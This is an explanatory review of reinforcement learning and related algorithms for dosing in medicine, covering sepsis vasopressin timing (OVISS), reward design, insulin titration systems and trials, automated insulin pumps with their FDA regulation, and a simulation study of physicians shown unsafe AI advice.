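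To find out whether this matters for patients, they ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal studies. A trained program simulated a competent clinician making decisions at irregular times. The researchers used its records to train three algorithms, either with the original timing or after converting the data to fixed intervals, and let the resulting policies treat the virtual patients. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician, and performance was up to 60% below that of policies trained on the original timing.

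Retrospective evaluation did not reveal the failure, because on data in two-hour or four-hour steps it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The estimates and the policies relied on the same distorted records, so they contained the same error. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural timing of decisions and using methods that allow for irregular intervals.

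The size of these effects may not carry over to sepsis. The simulated clinician made decisions at random times, whereas real doctors check deteriorating patients more often, and the experiment did not include the AI Clinician's type of algorithm. But the reversal of cause and effect appeared in real hospital records, and sepsis researchers commonly use the same four-hour steps.

### Trials and the UK studies

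Randomised trials have since tested part of the AI Clinician's strategy. Its policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor on average, which doctors can do without software. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trial in intensive care in which restricting fluid did not reduce mortality. In another trial, patients with early sepsis and low blood pressure received vasopressors sooner and less fluid, and about as many died as under a liberal-fluid approach. That trial ended early because continuing was unlikely to show a benefit. Patients in both trials had received substantial amounts of fluid before they joined. The results suggest that the general strategy is unlikely to have a large benefit, but choosing the right patients for it might still save lives.

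Only a study of the system in use could answer that. Komorowski and colleagues called for one in 2018. In their 2019 reply, they described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly. They imagined software that would read the electronic record in real time and suggest a dose, while the physician kept final authority.

Researchers at Imperial have planned two kinds of UK study. In *shadow mode*, the software receives data from current patients and makes recommendations that the treating staff do not see. This can show how often missing data stop the system from working, how much its doses differ from doctors' doses, and whether experts consider any of them dangerous. The system would also lose an advantage it had in 2018, when it could use some laboratory results before doctors would have had them. Shadow mode cannot show whether the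 advice helps, because the advice cannot affect care. In a real-time study, staff see the recommendations and may act on them, so researchers can study how the advice changes treatment. A randomised comparison would still be needed to show an effect on survival.

No results from the UK shadow-mode or real-time studies appear to have been published by December 2026. The group has tested how physicians react to unsafe doses, but in a simulated intensive care unit. Prospective trials are rare in this field. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of reinforcement learning from existing records, published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 evaluated their policies only on past data, two used a simulator, and three carried out a prospective trial with people.

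## When to start vasopressin: a single decision learned from records

The AI Clinician could not advise a doctor on when to add a second vasopressor. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) addressed only that question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. In the study, known as OVISS, they trained a reinforcement learning model for patients already receiving noradrenaline for septic shock. Each hour, the model chose between starting vasopressin and waiting.

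Vasopressin is a natural hormone that tightens blood vessels by a different mechanism from noradrenaline, and patients with septic shock tend to have too little of it. Adding it lets doctors use less noradrenaline, which at high doses can disturb the heart's rhythm and injure its muscle. Guidelines suggest vasopressin when noradrenaline alone does not raise blood pressure enough, and note that some doctors start it once the noradrenaline dose reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* that this range is based on experience, not trials. Practice varies widely, and some hospitals restrict the drug because of its cost.

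Randomised trials had not shown that vasopressin saves lives. In VASST, a trial of 778 patients described in *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, adding it to noradrenaline did not reduce deaths overall. But among patients with milder shock, 26.5% of those who received vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those on noradrenaline alone. This suggested that the drug might work better early, although the difference in its effect between milder and more severe shock could have arisen by chance (p = 0.10).

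### One yes-or-no choice an hour

The researchers built the model on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and validated it on 10,845 others, 628 from the same five hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other US hospitals. Each record began an hour after the onset of shock and ran for up to 120 hours, ending sooner if the patient left intensive care or had gone 12 hours without noradrenaline.

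The model's inputs included age, sex, weight, race and chronic illnesses, with hourly updates on blood pressure, noradrenaline dose, fluids, urine output, kidney function, ventilation, dialysis and steroid treatment. The updates also covered lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen, and the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24 (worst). The inputs did not include the source of the infection, culture results or when doctors controlled the source, for instance by draining an abscess.

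The training method, fitted Q-iteration, estimates Q by repeated regression, so the researchers did not have to sort patients into a fixed number of groups. The method can favour an action that doctors never took for patients in a given condition, according to *OVISS*, an appraisal on the critical care review site The Bottom Line. The OVISS study had no safeguard like the AI Clinician's rule against rare transitions.

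The model and the clinicians differed as follows in the 10,217 patients from other hospitals. All figures below the first row are medians at the time vasopressin began.

| | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Noradrenaline dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

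The model and the doctors disagree mainly about whether to give vasopressin at all. On average the model would start it only an hour earlier, and in the Boston data it would start it an hour later. The lower noradrenaline doses and SOFA scores are partly due to the many patients who were less sick and would get vasopressin from the model but did not get it from the doctors. Practice also varied by location, with doctors starting vasopressin at a median noradrenaline dose of 0.14 µg/kg/min in the California hospitals and 0.6 in a Pittsburgh hospital system. A rule that starts it at about 0.20 would therefore be early in Pittsburgh and late in California.

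### Lower mortality when care matched the rule

Importance sampling, the method used to score the AI Clinician, estimated the rule's advantage over the clinicians at 31 points on the reward scale (95% CI 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients set aside for validation, the interval was −48 to 129, too wide to be informative.

The better-known result is that the odds of death in hospital were lower when care matched the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% CI 0.73 to 0.91). For each hour of each record, the researchers checked whether the clinician had done what the rule recommended, either starting vasopressin or holding off. When care matched the rule, the odds of needing dialysis were also about half as high, while the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

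The researchers did not assign patients to matching care, so this result is an association. Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted the data to balance the severity measurements in the records, but factors missing from the records can still confound the result. They acknowledge that a doctor who starts vasopressin early may also be watching the patient more closely. The same doctor may have given the right antibiotic sooner. In *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that OVISS does not establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

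The *E-value* measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to account for the whole association. The formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio serves as an approximate risk ratio. Here 1 ÷ 0.81 is about 1.23, its square root is about 1.11, and the formula gives 1.46, the value in the paper. A hidden factor could therefore explain the result if it cut the risk of death by a factor of 1.46 and was 1.46 times as common when care matched the rule. Any single factor that was weaker in both respects could not. The paper describes the dangerous confounder as one that raises both adherence to the rule and mortality, but a factor like that would make the rule look harmful. The worry is about something that goes with adherence and with survival,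 as good general care might.

An E-value does not show whether such a factor exists. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading AI studies that uses OVISS as its example, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) consider the E-value of 1.46 moderate and think relatively small unrecorded differences could influence the results. Applying the same formula to the upper confidence limit, 0.91, gives only about 1.27, so an even weaker confounder could make the finding statistically non-significant.

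Other checks offer only limited reassurance. In one, the researchers tested an outcome that vasopressin should not affect, whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block. They found no significant association, but the odds ratio was 1.17 with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, so the test could have missed a bias about as large as the main effect. When they added characteristics of the hospital and intensive care unit to the Pittsburgh analysis, the odds ratio was 0.87 and its interval (0.75 to 1.01) just included 1, the value for no effect.

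They also compared the model with three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when the noradrenaline dose exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, and all three did worse than the clinicians. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start the drug later than current guidance suggests. They propose a threshold of 0.25 µg/kg/min as a fairer comparison, and OVISS does not show whether a complicated model would do better than that rule.

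A small study from one hospital shows how easily a simple rule can look good in records. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (De Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients in a unit whose protocol was to start vasopressin at 0.25 µg/kg/min and withhold it below that dose. Hospital mortality was 30.6% among patients whose care followed the protocol and 52.6% among the others, and the association remained after adjustment for severity. Nine of the 19 patients who started vasopressin earlier than the protocol allowed developed atrial fibrillation, an abnormal heart rhythm, compared with five of the 38 who should have received the drug under the protocol but did not. The OVISS model would often have started vasopressin below 0.25, so the two studies favour rules that conflict for many patients. Both rules may be better than usual care, but it is at least as likely that doctors find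 any rule easier to follow when a patient is doing well.

### The judgements inside a reward

Where the AI Clinician's reward depended only on survival, OVISS added points along the way. The Bottom Line lists them:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The patient survives the hour | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg and reaches at least 65 over the next four hours | +1 |
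| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Noradrenaline dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| The patient dies | −20 |

Each number reflects a judgement about what matters and how much. Murray and colleagues note that the values look clinically sensible but are not empirically calibrated, and The Bottom Line finds no sign that they reflect patients' preferences.

The Bottom Line compares a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours with one who dies there after 44. The first earns 24 points for survival. The second earns 44 and loses 20 for dying, which also leaves 24. Later points are discounted by 1% an hour, which puts the patient who died ahead, by about 22.8 to 21.4. The terms for survival and death therefore do not favor the survivor, though the other four rewards would usually separate the two patients. Because points stop when a patient leaves intensive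 care, a treatment that gets a survivor out a day sooner loses 24 points before discounting, more than the 20-point penalty for a death.

The points for improvement can also add up. An hour in which everything goes well earns up to 7 points, so three such hours can outweigh the penalty for a death. A single lasting fall in the SOFA score could earn 18 points in total, because it can count in the six-hour windows of six successive decisions. The Bottom Line objects to these windows because the Q recursion already accounts for future hours.

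Some of the points the model is trained to earn favour vasopressin whether or not it improves survival. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so doctors can reduce the noradrenaline dose, which earns the model a point. The usual version of the SOFA score counts noradrenaline but not vasopressin, so replacing noradrenaline with vasopressin could lower the score and earn 3 more points even if no organ has recovered. This may partly explain why the model would give vasopressin to 87% of patients. Retraining the model without the points for noradrenaline and SOFA would test this directly.

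When Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted every component equally or used two-hour steps, the model's advantage was no longer statistically significant. When they raised the discount from 1% to 5% an hour, so that a reward a day away kept about 29% of its value instead of 79%, the odds ratio for death changed to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

A different reward produces a different rule, and the rule learned from equal weights may be worse. If so, the reported benefit depends on a particular set of weights that nobody has independently justified. Murray and colleagues suggest a more useful check, which is to make the penalty for death larger than the smaller rewards could ever total.

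### Learning the reward from doctors' notes

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tried to avoid choosing weights by hand. They used a language model to score 25,370 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis in Boston from 1 to 5, based on each patient's discharge summary, the account doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. A patient who recovered well got 5, and one who survived with severe unresolved complications got 3. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model's scores agreed with theirs almost as well as their scores agreed with each other (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

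The researchers then paired patients who had different scores and trained a neural network to give each four-hour step a reward, so that the better-scored patient in a pair would have the higher total. The basic formula is

P(A did better than B) = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is a patient's total reward. If A's total is one point higher than B's, the formula gives a 73% probability that A had the better course, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the scores. Pairs with a large difference in scores counted for more, as did summaries with more to say about sepsis treatment.

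The researchers used this reward to learn a policy that chooses among the same 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors as the AI Clinician, and compared it with policies learned from hand-made rewards. Agreement with the new policy was about as closely related to survival as agreement with a policy rewarded only for survival, and more closely related to faster recovery from shock and to days without organ support. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

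These results are again associations between good outcomes and doses that matched the policy's, which Gottesman and colleagues had reproduced with random doses. Tan and colleagues tested a random policy as a check and found only weak or inconsistent associations for it, which strengthens their evidence. They also report that patients whose treatment departed from the policy received more drugs and fluid. The policy itself partly explains this finding, because it recommends little treatment for most patients and so disagrees most with doctors who gave a lot.

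The method still depends on value judgements, which the researchers now make when they write the scoring instructions. Deaths after a rapid or potentially modifiable decline scored 1 and deaths after a long and largely irreversible illness scored 2, but some patients would prefer the quicker death. Discharge summaries also give the doctor's view of the stay, which the patient may not share.

### Trials of earlier vasopressin

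Randomised trials can test whether an earlier start helps patients on average, even if no doctor uses the OVISS model. The first large one, VASSPR, took place in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternated monthly between starting vasopressin at a noradrenaline-equivalent dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and starting it at 0.4. The electronic record included an order for nurses to begin the drug when the patient reached the threshold, but clinicians could choose another threshold or leave vasopressin out. Peltan and colleagues expected about 2,050 patients by the close of enrolment in July 2025.

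VASSPR's result appears to be negative. Europa Press (2026), in *Sepsis*, reported in October that researchers at Intermountain Health, which ran the trial, had found no improvement in survival from giving a drug for septic shock earlier, a description that fits VASSPR. One of the trial's thresholds is below the typical starting doses of both the model and the clinicians, and the other is above both, so the result is evidence against a large benefit from simply starting sooner.

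A smaller effect remains possible. The planned trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. If the odds ratio of 0.81 from OVISS applied to the 33.0% baseline, mortality would fall to about 28.5%, a slightly smaller difference than the trial was designed to detect. Nearly 30% of the expected patients would never need enough noradrenaline to reach even the lower threshold, so the choice of strategy could not affect them.

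NoVa, a Brazilian trial, compares more extreme strategies in a planned 2,800 patients. According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2024) reproduces, one group receives vasopressin straight away while doctors reduce noradrenaline as far as they can. The other receives vasopressin only if noradrenaline exceeds 0.5 µg/kg/min. The main outcome is death or dialysis within 28 days, so NoVa tests both the lower mortality and the lower need for dialysis seen in OVISS. However, staff know which treatment each patient is getting, which could influence their decisions to start dialysis. The trial was still recruiting in mid-2026, and follow-up for the main outcome is expected to finish in August 2027.

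A smaller trial at the Cleveland Clinic, CASPER-Pilot, tests whether software can change when doctors start vasopressin. Its entry on Syfrah gives a target of 300 patients in one intensive care unit. An alert in the electronic record prompts the clinician to start vasopressin when the noradrenaline dose is between 10 and 20 micrograms a minute in the early group, or between 20 and 35 in the late group. For an 80 kg patient, the early range is about 0.13 to 0.25 µg/kg/min. The main outcome is the noradrenaline dose at which vasopressin begins, which can show whether doctors act on the alerts. The trial is too small to settle whether patients live longer. It was due to finish in May 2026, but Clinical Trials Finder's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* still listed it as recruiting in June.

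All three trials use fixed thresholds, whereas OVISS claims that a model can pick the right hour for each patient. To test that claim, researchers would have to show the model's recommendations to some care teams and not to others. Adding a third group that starts vasopressin at the fixed threshold of 0.25 µg/kg/min would show whether the model improves on a simple rule.

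## Insulin dosing: frequent feedback and randomised trials

Insulin is a hormone that lowers blood glucose by helping tissues absorb it. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they need injections or a pump. In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to its own insulin, and many patients eventually need injections too. The right dose changes with meals, exercise, illness and other drugs, so someone has to keep adjusting it.

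Insulin dosing is easier for software than sepsis treatment in some ways. The dose is a number that a system can raise or lower by a single unit. Glucose readings show the effect within hours, and if one dose is too small, the next can be larger. An insulin system gets a new reading before almost every dose, whereas the AI Clinician learned only from whether patients survived. Developers can also practise on virtual patients, as Frost and colleagues did. The simulator described in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) models how people absorb meals and injected insulin.

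The main danger is hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness and occasionally death. High glucose for an afternoon usually does little lasting harm, but a severe low can be dangerous within minutes. The patient then needs sugar, because injected insulin cannot be removed and a smaller next dose would come too late. Trials usually measure *time in range*, the share of the day that a patient's glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). They report time below 70 separately, since a patient can have a good average and still have dangerous lows.

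### RL-DITR: practising on a model of the patient

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The researchers used the records of 12,981 patients from two Shanghai hospitals, covering 119,941 days of treatment, and divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime.

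The system consists of a patient model and a policy. The patient model is a neural network that takes a patient's history and a proposed insulin dose and predicts the patient's next state, including the glucose level. During training, the policy proposes a dose, the patient model predicts the response, and the policy proposes another dose for the predicted state. The policy can therefore try sequences of doses that no doctor gave, without risk to anyone. In use, the system plans seven steps (one day) ahead and keeps the ten most promising sequences at each step.

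The reward depends on glucose, but the published formula seems to have a misplaced bracket, since taken literally it gives a normal reading the worst possible score. With the bracket where the formula's constants require it, the reward peaks at 1 when glucose is about 112 mg/dL and falls to 0 at both 70 and 180. Above 180 it declines gradually, reaching −1 at about 220, but any reading below 70 scores −1. A reading just below 70 is therefore penalised as heavily as one of about 220, which should lead to cautious dosing. However, −1 is also the minimum, so a reading of 69 scores the same as a life-threatening 35.

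A policy trained this way can be only as good as the patient model. The model predicted glucose up to a day ahead, with an average error of 38 mg/dL in the main test data. With an error of that size, a patient with a forecast of 105 mg/dL could really be at 67. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained the policy to stay close to the doses that doctors had given. This guards against the extreme advice that Gottesman and colleagues found in sepsis policies, but it limits how far the system can improve on the doctors.

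RL-DITR was tested in stages, first on past records, where its doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units. This difference measures how closely the system imitates doctors, though Wang and colleagues count it as a sign of better dosing. They also found that glucose control was best when the doctor's dose matched the system's. Gottesman and colleagues had reproduced this kind of association with random doses for sepsis.

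A comparison with expert opinion was more informative. Three specialists chose doses for 40 past patients, and the researchers measured how far RL-DITR and 15 other physicians were from the specialists' choices. The average difference was 1.18 units for RL-DITR, 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior physicians. In a separate test with patients from another hospital, specialists who did not know which plan was which preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating doctor's about 64% of the time. These results make it plausible that the advice is sensible, but they cannot show what would have happened to the patients if it had been followed.

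The last stage was a trial in 16 hospital patients, who received RL-DITR's doses for up to five days if their doctor agreed. Mean glucose fell from 200 mg/dL on the first day to 155 mg/dL on the last. Time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below 70 mg/dL barely changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

The trial had no comparison group. The patients were in hospital with poorly controlled diabetes, ate standard meals and had their insulin adjusted daily, so they would probably have improved without RL-DITR. To calculate the sample size, the researchers assumed that doctors' own adjustments would lower glucose by about 45 mg/dL, which is also how much it fell with RL-DITR. The trial shows that a ward can use the system, but not whether its doses are better than a doctor's.

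### A different algorithm goes to trial

The same Shanghai hospital, Zhongshan, also developed iNCDSS, with several of the same researchers. The two systems use different algorithms but are easy to confuse, because both show doses to doctors on the hospital's ordering screen. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes iNCDSS, which uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The team trained it on 38,406 insulin doses given to 3,275 patients. It learned to predict the dose a doctor would choose, with no reward or planning ahead.

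*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial of iNCDSS and cites Chen and colleagues for its algorithm. The result is therefore evidence for software that imitates doctors' dosing and cannot show that reinforcement learning works.

The trial took place in the endocrinology wards of three Shanghai hospitals and included 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. On the first day, doctors chose an insulin regimen for every patient. For the next five days, 75 patients received doses that iNCDSS recommended and a physician reviewed on the morning round, and 74 received doses chosen by senior physicians with more than ten years' experience. Patients did not know which group they were in. All patients wore a glucose sensor, but the doctors could not use its readings, and both groups' doses were based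 on finger-prick tests.

Average time in range was 76.4% with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the senior physicians. After adjustment for hospital and earlier glucose control, the difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% CI −2.7 to 8.0). This was a *non-inferiority trial*, designed to test whether a new treatment is worse than the usual one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. It does not show that iNCDSS is better, because the interval includes zero.

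Here the margin was 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. At the lower end of the interval, −2.7 points, patients would spend about 39 minutes a day less in range with iNCDSS than with the senior physicians. That loss is smaller than the margin, so iNCDSS passed. With an interval from −8 to 9, the system would have failed even with a slightly better average, because the data would not have ruled out an unacceptable loss. With an interval from −5 to −1, it would have passed, although the data would have shown that the software was worse.

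The conclusion therefore depends on the margin. *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested another physician-supervised algorithm, this one for insulin doses before meals, in 119 patients at a Beijing hospital.

| | iNCDSS | Meal-dose algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range with software | 76.4% (mean) | 72.4% (median) |
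| Time in range with physicians alone | 73.6% (mean) | 71.2% (median) |
| Difference in points (95% CI) | 2.7 (−2.7 to 8.0) | 1.33 (−6.00 to 10.94) |
| Largest acceptable loss in points | 6 | 7.5 |

With a 6-point margin, the Beijing algorithm's result would have fallen exactly at the limit. Both margins are researchers' choices. Ying and colleagues based theirs on the average and spread of time in range in earlier studies, and did not argue that patients would accept losing 86 minutes in range a day.

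Non-inferiority is easier to show when the two groups are more alike. In the iNCDSS trial, doctors had chosen the starting regimen for both groups, and five days gave the doses little time to diverge. A smaller doubt comes from the registry entry, Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital's *Study to Assess the Efficacy and Safety of iNCDSS* (2020). When it was last updated in March 2022, six months after the trial had begun, it still listed 106 patients, four hospitals and seven days of treatment, and it gave no non-inferiority margin. Registry entries often lag behind protocols, and the main outcome was the same, but readers have to rely on the published paper for the claim that the margin was set in advance.

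The trial found no sign that iNCDSS increased low glucose. Patients spent 3.3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL with iNCDSS and 3.1% with the senior physicians, and no one in either group fell below 40. But because severe lows were measured in 75 patients over five days, the true rate could still be as high as about 4% of patients. Ying and colleagues also set no margin for low glucose. Liu and colleagues set a margin of 2 percentage points for time below 54 mg/dL, and their algorithm met it.

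Even so, this is much better evidence than exists for the sepsis systems. It needed far fewer patients than VASSPR because a glucose sensor records throughout the day how well the doses are working, while each VASSPR patient contributed a single outcome, alive or dead. But time in range over five days is a stand-in for what patients care about, such as avoiding blindness and kidney failure years later.

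The patients were also easier to treat than many hospital patients. The trial excluded people having surgery and those with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, whose glucose can change quickly. Zhongshan planned a further randomised trial of AI-assisted insulin dosing, *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*, with 140 patients. It was still recruiting in August 2025.

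Senior endocrinologists are a high standard for comparison, and most people with diabetes adjust their insulin without one. The University of Virginia's *New CDT algorithm can better manage type 2 diabetes, study finds* (2026) describes a 16-week trial with 30 participants. Those who followed weekly dose advice from an algorithm connected to a glucose sensor increased the share of time their glucose was in the target range from 54.1% to 75.3%. The comparison group tested their blood and adjusted their own doses, so some of the improvement may be due to the sensor rather than the algorithm.

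Randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing remain scarce. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) searched for trials up to July 2026 and found seven that qualified, most of them in type 1 diabetes. None reported an increase in severe low blood sugar, but the trials were small and short, and one had just six participants.

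### What a 98% acceptance rate can show

Before the randomised trial, Chen and colleagues tried iNCDSS on 23 patients without a comparison group. Mean glucose fell from 203 to 142 mg/dL over about a week, and physicians accepted 97.8% of the recommended doses. In the later trial, physicians accepted 752 of 760 recommended doses, or 98.9%. These acceptance rates do not necessarily mean that experts had confidence in the system.

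High acceptance rates are equally compatible with doctors who hardly looked at the recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are dangerous. A careful doctor who rejects those 20 and a doctor who rejects 20 at random both accept 98%, but the second lets nearly all the dangerous doses through. It matters which doses the doctors rejected, and the acceptance rate doesn't show this.

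High agreement is also to be expected from the way iNCDSS works. On test data, its doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 6.9%, or about 1.4 units on a dose of 20. Few doctors would bother to change a dose over a difference that small, whether or not they had thought about the recommendation.

RL-DITR's record has the same ambiguity. Endocrinologists at the bedside reviewed 40 of its plans, and again at least two weeks later, after working with the system. The share they were willing to adopt rose to 77.5%, and in the 16-patient trial doctors adopted 90.2% of recommendations. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as growing trust. Doctors may have come to trust the system because they saw its advice work, or they may have grown used to agreeing with it, which would be automation bias. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to include some doses they know are wrong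 among the recommendations. They can't ethically do that with real patients, so the test requires a simulation.

### Pumps that dose without approval

Automated insulin delivery omits this approval step. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and sends the reading to a controller, which adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. The controller can make up to 288 decisions a day, far too many for anyone to approve. In the scheme set out earlier, this counts as acting within limits set by a clinician, although the patient sets some of them too.

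Many controllers use *model predictive control*. A mathematical model forecasts glucose under several possible doses, and the controller chooses the dose with the best forecast, then repeats the calculation at the next reading. RL-DITR plans in a similar way, but its patient model comes from hospital records, whereas a conventional controller uses equations for how insulin and glucose behave. Learned controllers are beginning to appear. The six-person trial that Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed used a small neural network that copied a conventional algorithm, and 99% of its tiny doses were within about 0.03 units of the algorithm's doses.

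People and software share the work in Insulet's Omnipod 5. A clinician has to prescribe it. The patient can choose a glucose target between 100 and 150 mg/dL and can switch from automated to manual mode, in which the pump follows a preset programme. In automated mode, the algorithm raises, lowers or pauses insulin according to current and predicted glucose. It alerts the patient when glucose is low or when insulin delivery has reached its maximum. With most such systems, patients still enter their meals, because injected insulin acts too slowly for the controller to catch up with a large meal.

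The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts these controllers in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. New kinds of device start in class III, the strictest, unless the agency decides otherwise. In December 2019 it put Control-IQ, a controller made by Tandem Diabetes Care, in class II, and it wrote the decision into regulation with its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). Manufacturers can bring later products to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

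In return, manufacturers must meet requirements specific to this type of device. They need clinical data from the kind of people who will use it, and proof that those people can operate it safely. The device must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump, and it may normally connect only to sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for the purpose. It must also record its commands, faults and alarms, so that if a patient is harmed, investigators can work out whether the sensor, controller or pump failed. Because three companies may have made those parts, the manufacturer also needs a plan for who handles complaints and reports injuries.

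Software that only advises health professionals on pump settings has its own class II rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358*. The software's label must describe the data it needs, the dosing recommendations it gives and its limitations.

Once a controller is on the market, changes can be cleared with less evidence from patients. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm that lowers the minimum glucose target from 110 to 100 mg/dL and lets users acknowledge one of the alerts and stay in automated mode. The supporting study was another non-inferiority comparison, but it compared simulated patients at the new target with real-world results at the old one. A lower target leaves less margin above 70 mg/dL, the threshold for low glucose, so the reassurance about lows depends on how well the simulation represents real people.

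### Trials of automated delivery

Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, assigned two-thirds of 319 adults to automated delivery and left the rest on their usual method for 13 weeks. Time in the target glucose range rose from 48% to 64% with automated delivery and from 51% to 52% without it. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% CI 11 to 17), or about 3.4 hours a day. Glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months, fell by 0.6 percentage points more with automated delivery than without it.

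Both groups wore glucose sensors, so the sensor alone cannot explain the gain. Unlike in the iNCDSS trial, the software did better than the care it was compared with, but that was patients' usual care, not daily adjustment by a senior endocrinologist. Tandem funded the trial.

*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 786 participants and estimated an even larger gain of 22 points. But many studies in type 2 diabetes have been small (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026, *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery*), so the single large trial is probably the better guide to what an ordinary patient can expect.

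The evidence in type 1 diabetes is similar. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (2025) combined seven randomised trials of Control-IQ and found that it increased time in the target glucose range by about 12 percentage points. Low blood glucose during the day did not fall significantly. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) describes a trial of the same system in 102 children aged two to five, who are too young to manage their own insulin. Children using the system also gained about 12 percentage points, or three hours a day.

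These pumps act faster than any adviser and with less supervision, yet severe hypoglycaemia has been rare in the trials. One reason is that each dose is small. A person who needs 15 units of background insulin a day gets about 0.05 units every five minutes, and the controller can stop the flow at the next reading if glucose starts to fall. A doctor who approves 15 units of long-acting insulin in the morning cannot take it back once it has been injected. The protection fails if the sensor keeps reading too high, so the FDA restricts which sensors a controller may use.

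Automated insulin delivery also fails when the controller is off. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026), a review, describes a trial in 26 people on dialysis, whose insulin needs are hard to predict. Each spent 20 days on a fully automated system and 20 on conventional treatment. Time in range was 52.8% with the automated system and 37.7% with conventional treatment, and time below 70 mg/dL was slightly lower with the automated system. One participant had a severe low during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. In the larger trial by Kudva and colleagues, one patient on automated delivery had a severe low and nobody in the comparison group did, which is too few events to show whether the pumps make severe lows more or less common.

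## Intensive care physicians given unsafe dosing advice

The high acceptance rates for iNCDSS did not show whether doctors would refuse a dangerous dose. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this for sepsis at Imperial College London, with a mannequin as the patient, in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025). Three of the researchers, including Komorowski, had helped to build the AI Clinician.

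### A ward round with a mannequin

Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each assessed six patients in a simulation suite. They could examine the mannequin, read the monitor, the paper chart and a handover note, and question a nurse, played by a researcher who gave standard answers. Each physician then chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. A screen then showed the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation. The physician answered the same questions again and said whether they would stop the AI's doses if the patient were about to receive them automatically. This last answer distinguished doses the physician thought dangerous from those that only differed from their own choice.

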